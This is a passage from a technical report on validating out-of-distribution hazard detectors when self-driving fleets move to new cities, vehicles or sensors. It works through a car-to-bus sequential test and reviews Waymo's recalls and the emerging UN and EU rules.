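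Gscore also worked when other collections, such as clothing or faces, replaced CIFAR-10 as the normal images. But the normal test images always came from the same collection as the training images, so the tests never included ordinary images that looked unfamiliar. Such images are the main problem after a move. If half the streets in a new city get high scores and there are no hazards, the scores form two well-separated humps and Gscore predicts excellent detection, although every image in the second hump is a false alarm. If hazards score like ordinary road, their scores fall in the first hump and can't be told apart from the rest. By the two-world theorem, no formula based on the scores alone can avoid this ambiguity.

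Rare hazards are a further obstacle. Zhang and colleagues found that the relation between Gscore and performance weakened when normal images outnumbered unknown ones by more than ten to one, and the ratio on a road is far higher. A fleet would also need many labelled sites to fit the regression, which would predict FPR95, not the figure the fleet needs.

Combining unlabelled data with a few labels is more promising. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating how the scores of several classifiers are distributed within each true class. The method keeps the known labels and estimates the probability that each unlabelled example belongs to each class. With 20 to 100 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, its errors were on average 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone. The tests covered hospital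 records, online comments, molecules and text.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. A fleet can ensure this by labelling a random sample from the target. But 100 random images from a road will probably contain no hazard, leaving only unlabelled scores as a basis for guessing what hazards look like. The method could still be useful for estimating how well the main network labels cars and pedestrians at the target.

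### A worked test for a move from car to bus

For example, the operator of a self-driving car fleet may want to use the cars' OOD detector on a bus in the same city. The operator might allow at most one false alarm per ten hours and want the detector to catch at least 95% of unknown objects in each of four groups: small and large objects, each by day and at night.

The bus will travel at up to 40 km/h and brake at 2.5 m/s² to protect standing passengers. With a one-second delay, it needs 36 m to stop, so an alarm that starts any closer to an object counts as a miss. Before anyone drives, the team writes down this distance, the definition of an alarm, the test objects and the things that count as ordinary.

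First, a car from the old fleet and the bus cover the same streets, one shortly after the other, with human drivers. They drive for 50 hours, spread over different days, times and weather. Both log every score, but neither reacts to alarms. Counting the bus's false alarms at the threshold carried over from the old fleet shows how the move affected the false-alarm rate. If both vehicles raise an alarm at the same shopfront, the cause is probably the street. If only the bus does, the cause is more likely the new sensors or their position.

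**2. Recalibrate.** The team divides the bus's 50 hours into 300 ten-minute stretches and sets the new threshold at the highest ordinary score. If new stretches resemble these, each has a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding the threshold, or about one false alarm per 50 hours. After this, nobody changes the model or the threshold.

**3. Approach the objects.** On a closed road, the car and the bus approach each object in turn. Within each group, the team draws the objects at random from the list, without repeats. Some approaches have no object. The vehicles log their scores, so the team can count the misses at both the carried and the new threshold from the same approaches.

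The pairs separate objects that are hard for any vehicle from those that only the bus misses. Suppose the car catches nine objects that the bus misses, and the bus catches two that the car misses. If the vehicles were equally good, a split at least this lopsided in the car's favour would occur only 3.3% of the time. The bus is probably worse, even if it meets the 95% requirement.

**4. Counting false alarms on new drives.** The team drives the bus again with the new threshold and counts the false alarms. The first 50 hours cannot be used for this test because the team chose the threshold to give no false alarms in those hours.

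The team also needs a rule for when to stop testing, because giving the bus several chances to pass makes a wrong approval more likely. For example, a team could approve the bus after 30 hours without a false alarm, or failing that, after 47 hours with at most one, or 63 hours with at most two. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing a bus whose false-alarm rate is exactly at the limit, but trying all three in turn raises that chance to about 9%.

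A likelihood ratio avoids this. It compares a good bus, with one false alarm in 50 hours, with a bad one, with one in ten hours. After $T$ hours and $k$ false alarms, the ratio is

$$R = \left(\frac{0.02}{0.1}\right)^{k} e^{(0.1 - 0.02)\,T}.$$

The team approves the bus on this point when $R$ reaches 20. For a bad bus, the average value of $R$ never rises above its starting value of 1, so the chance that $R$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks the results. The confidence sequences that Vishwakarma and colleagues use also remain valid under repeated checks, since they don't require a sample size fixed in advance.

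The same calculation works for objects, with a miss rate of 1% for a good bus and 5% for a bad one. If the ratio falls to 1/20 instead, the team stops and rejects the bus. In practice, the rules are simple:

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | After 37.4 hours with none; each false alarm adds 20.1 hours | 2 in the first 2.8 hours, 3 in the first 22.9 or 4 in the first 43.0 |
| Objects, in each group | After 73 catches with no miss; each miss adds 39 catches | 2 misses before the 6th catch, 3 before the 45th or 4 before the 84th |

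A bus with one false alarm in 50 hours would need about 63 hours on average to pass the false-alarm test. In a group where it catches 99% of objects, it would need about 120 approaches to pass, or about 480 for all four groups. The bus has to pass the false-alarm test and the test for every group, so if it is bad on even one of these tests, the chance of approving it is at most 5%.

Many current OOD detectors would fail the object test. LIDO, for example, performed very poorly at 40 to 50 m in the LiDAR tests. A lower speed might solve the problem, because at 25 km/h the bus needs only 17 m to stop. The team can plan for that speed from the start and judge the same approaches at both distances, as long as it requires stronger evidence at each distance. Raising the required ratio from 20 to 40 keeps the combined risk at 5%.

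If the bus fails at both speeds, the logged scores show whether any other threshold would have met both limits. If so, the team can test that threshold, but only on new drives with new objects. Otherwise the scores of hazards and ordinary scenes overlap too much, and the operator has to retrain the model or change the sensors. A small labelled sample from the bus may be enough for retraining, as it was for the object detector on the Japanese bus. The retrained model needs a new threshold, so the test restarts from step 1.

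## What operating fleets and safety rules show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has recently moved its driving system to new cities, to freeways and to a vehicle with different sensors. It has described how it makes these moves, but its blog posts about them don't mention an OOD detector or give figures on how well its vehicles recognise unknown objects before or after a move. Other operators, such as Zoox, Baidu and Pony.ai, may publish more.

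### New cities

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow within weeks. In each city, the company compares its driving performance with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, refines its AI where necessary, and then validates the result on the road and in simulation. Waymo says it finds fewer peculiarities with each new city, but it doesn't list them or say what the baseline measures.

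Waymo (2026) began its work in Sacramento by manually driving its existing Jaguar I-PACE cars there. This changes the place but keeps the same vehicle and sensors, so any new problem probably comes from the place. The Indian camera benchmark could not separate the effects of place and equipment as cleanly.

Comparing driving performance tests the whole system, which is what passengers care about, but it can miss the OOD detector's errors. If the detector fails to flag a crate at the side of the road and the car passes safely, the error doesn't affect the driving results.

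In its *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable" to new environments and says it completes a thorough validation before driverless operation in any new area. The operational design domain described in the filing covers all road types, speed limits and times of day, and all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice. Apart from the map, this description had not changed since March 2025, and it applies to both the Jaguar and the new vehicle.

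A monitor built on that description would flag little except snow, ice and the edge of the mapped area. Waymo sets tighter limits in its daily operations, where it can restrict driving by time, weather or road feature. A design-domain monitor would need to check driving conditions against those daily limits.

### A new vehicle with fewer sensors

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced driverless operation of its sixth-generation system on the Ojai, an electric vehicle previously called the Zeekr. It also plans to use the system on the Hyundai IONIQ 5. According to Electrek, the system has 13 cameras (down from 29), four LiDARs (down from five) and six radars. The cameras have a new 17-megapixel sensor, and Waymo redesigned how the LiDAR illuminates a scene and processes the data.

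The move therefore changed the vehicle body and the number and type of sensors at the same time. Waymo says it can reconfigure its sensors and "generalize our AI" to suit each vehicle, and that the new system draws on nearly 200 million driverless miles. It does not say how much it retrained or how many new recordings it needed. The Japanese taxi-to-bus study, by contrast, published results for each amount of extra training data.

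Waymo says that the new cameras outperform the old ones, which may well help with small hazards. But Waymo also uses the higher resolution to see around the vehicle with fewer cameras. If each camera covers a wider angle, some of the extra pixels go into the wider view, and the number of pixels on a distant crate grows by a smaller factor than the camera's total.

### How Waymo judges readiness

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. Each approval covers one configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle platform, for one use. Some of the criteria could indirectly reveal an OOD detector's errors, though none is a detection rate for unknown objects. The pairing in this table is an inference, since the paper does not discuss OOD detectors in these terms.

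| Problem with an OOD detector | Criterion that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Impeded progress: rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
| Missed objects that lead to crashes or near misses | Predicted collision risk: collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Dangerous situations that nobody had listed | High-severity assessment, which considers how often new ones turn up |
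| Problems that appear only in service | Field safety: continuous monitoring, with the power to suspend the service |

The discovery rate in the third row is useful when moving a detector. If a fleet keeps finding new kinds of dangerous situation in a city, its list of them is probably still incomplete. A low rate is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a fleet that fails to notice new situations also has a low rate.

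Waymo combines tests of a new configuration with data from earlier ones that "remain behaviorally relevant". An OOD detector's false-alarm and detection rates measured before a sensor change may no longer be relevant in this way. Favarò and colleagues write that a new sensor suite or base vehicle may lead to additional reviews, but they do not say what those reviews must include.

Approval also sets the conditions of the launch. Waymo can introduce a release gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide the permitted miles among cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different rainfall, where the same permitted weather range involves different uncertainty. A mileage cap limits the harm from an undetected problem, which is sensible when nobody knows how well a component has transferred, but it also slows the collection of evidence from the new city.

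The paper leaves out the numerical targets. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for readiness. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, came to a similar conclusion. Its participants found it harder to decide whether their test evidence was sufficient than to produce more.

Reusing evidence is also an open problem. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), four practitioners at one company proposed twelve questions about testing automated vehicles, including how to build safety evidence that remains usable through rapid model changes and over-the-air updates.

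### What the rules require after a change

California requires approval for both kinds of move. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved Waymo's larger territory and the Ojai on 21 November 2025. Waymo then had to submit an updated Passenger Safety Plan to the Public Utilities Commission, which requires an update when a change materially affects the plan. Manufacturers generally need no federal approval before deployment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

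New international rules are coming. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as covering passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

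Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless countries object within six months of notification. That period ends in late January 2027 at the earliest.

The rules require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems (UN News, 2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft technical regulation, adds that these systems must cover the vehicle's whole life, including after deployment. Manufacturers must also support their safety claims with track tests, road tests and simulation.

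According to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs, both drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Under this approach, a manufacturer would have to justify both the target it sets for detecting unknown objects, such as 95%, and how it tests whether the system meets that target.

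GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal to change the safety-case guidance by replacing "no new behaviours or traffic flows" with wording that also mentions traffic density and "dynamic element types". The phrase seems to set a condition for relying on existing evidence in a new setting, such as another city. If so, auto-rickshaws would be a reason to gather new evidence, even on otherwise familiar roads. The final guidance may differ from the proposal.

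UN vehicle regulations also generally require a manufacturer to report changes to an approved vehicle type. The approval authority then decides whether to require more tests. A new LiDAR would probably count as a change. A new city might count only if the approval specifies where the system may operate.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), is also in force. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), which predates the amendment, found that the EU rules tie the criteria for acceptable risk to the operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, lacks that link. Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that extends its design domain therefore cannot assume that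 the old criteria still fit.

Three engineering standards fill in some of the detail:

- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation. A network that labels a mattress as road is an example.
- UL 4600 describes what the safety case for an autonomous product should contain, and expects developers to keep it up to date as the product and its surroundings change.
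- ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles.

All three guide the developer's reasoning and evidence, but none sets a minimum rate at which a moved OOD detector must detect unknown objects.

### Recalls: failing to notice and failing to respond

Waymo's recalls show that a vehicle must respond safely to a hazard as well as notice it. The table lists what the vehicles noticed separately from what they did. The descriptions come mostly from Waymo's own recall reports to NHTSA.

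| Recall | What happened | Did the vehicle notice? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus set off again too early | Yes |
| Flooded road, May 2026 | A car detected possibly impassable water, slowed down and drove on | Yes |
| Freeway construction in Phoenix, July 2026 | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs in six events | No |
| Freeway construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, same recall | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Unclear |
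| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | A car followed an officer's directions, something blocked the officer from view, and the car had a collision | Yes, at first |

TTNews reports that the flood happened in San Antonio, one of the five cities that Waymo had announced the previous November. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the empty car detected the water on a road with a 40 mph limit and continued at reduced speed. A better OOD detector would probably not have helped, because the car had already detected the water but lacked an adequate response to it.

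The recall covered 3,791 vehicles across fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so the weakness was not specific to San Antonio or to one set of sensors. The new city may have exposed the weakness rather than caused it. As a first remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its vehicles away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is much quicker than retraining a network.

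The clearest failure to notice was in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise closure signs and entered planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo says the cars in the Bay Area wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report does not break down the seven cars by problem.

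Even the Phoenix cases do not show that an OOD detector failed. Cones and signs are familiar objects on American roads, so anomaly segmentation should give them low scores. The cars needed to interpret them correctly, for example by treating a lane as closed when a row of cones blocks it, even if a car fits between two of the cones. Waymo's cars could pass a demanding test of detecting mattresses and crates and still have this problem.

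Waymo extended its public service to freeways only in November 2025, starting with three areas, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. By November 2026 it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Extending a service to new roads in a familiar city can therefore cause as much trouble as moving it to another city.

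After Waymo finished installing the construction-zone remedy on 29 June 2026, three more of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company paused freeway driving elsewhere too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo then issued another recall for closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

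These failures came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Trips past the same closure by cars running the same software are far from independent trials, as are successive camera frames.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict the behaviour of other road users. An existing feature, meant to stop cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, then began to malfunction. The recall involved no move to a new city, sensor or vehicle, but a software update could also cause problems for an OOD detector that has been moved. The detector's scores and threshold might stay the same while the update changes what the car does with its alarms.

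### What field records can and cannot show

Field records include objects and situations that no test designer thought of, at their real frequency. They also measure actual harm, which no OOD benchmark can do. Waymo (2026) estimates from 270 million driverless miles that its system reduces injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians by 93% and those involving cyclists by 86%.

But such totals are weak evidence of how well one component works in one new city. Suppose vehicles meet a dangerous unknown object once every 100,000 miles, and one missed object in ten leads to a crash. In its first million miles in the city, a fleet would meet about ten such objects. The chance of no crash from a missed object would be 95% with an OOD detector that misses 5% of them, and 82% with one that misses 20%. A million miles without such a crash would therefore hardly help to tell which detector the fleet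 was using.

Fleet-wide averages can also hide a detector's poor performance after a move. If an OOD detector misses 5% of objects in its old cities and 50% in a new city that accounts for 1% of encounters, the overall miss rate rises only from 5% to about 5.5%.

Many misses go unrecorded. The first known event in the school-bus recall had led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The company knew of 12 related citations, but its report does not give the total number of events. If a car fails to detect an object on the road but does not hit it, the mistake is even less likely to come to light, because no police officer or bus camera is there to record it.

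Remote assistance can also hide an OOD detector's failures. Part of Waymo's construction-zone remedy was to let its remote staff help more when a car enters such a zone. If a person resolves a confusing scene, the trip may end normally, but the trip record does not show whether the car flagged the problem or a person noticed it first. An operator that wants to evaluate its detector would have to record that separately.

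When Waymo makes several changes at once, it is hard to tell which ones worked. The construction-zone remedy improved recognition, changed the priority of different hazards and lowered the cars' speed in suspected construction zones. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, and Waymo changed its operations at the same time. If incidents had stopped, it would have been unclear which change was responsible. The school-bus fix also included other improvements, and NHTSA is now investigating whether it worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

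Waymo could avoid some of these problems by driving Jaguars and Ojais with the same software release on the same California streets and comparing their false alarms, as in the first step of the car-to-bus test.
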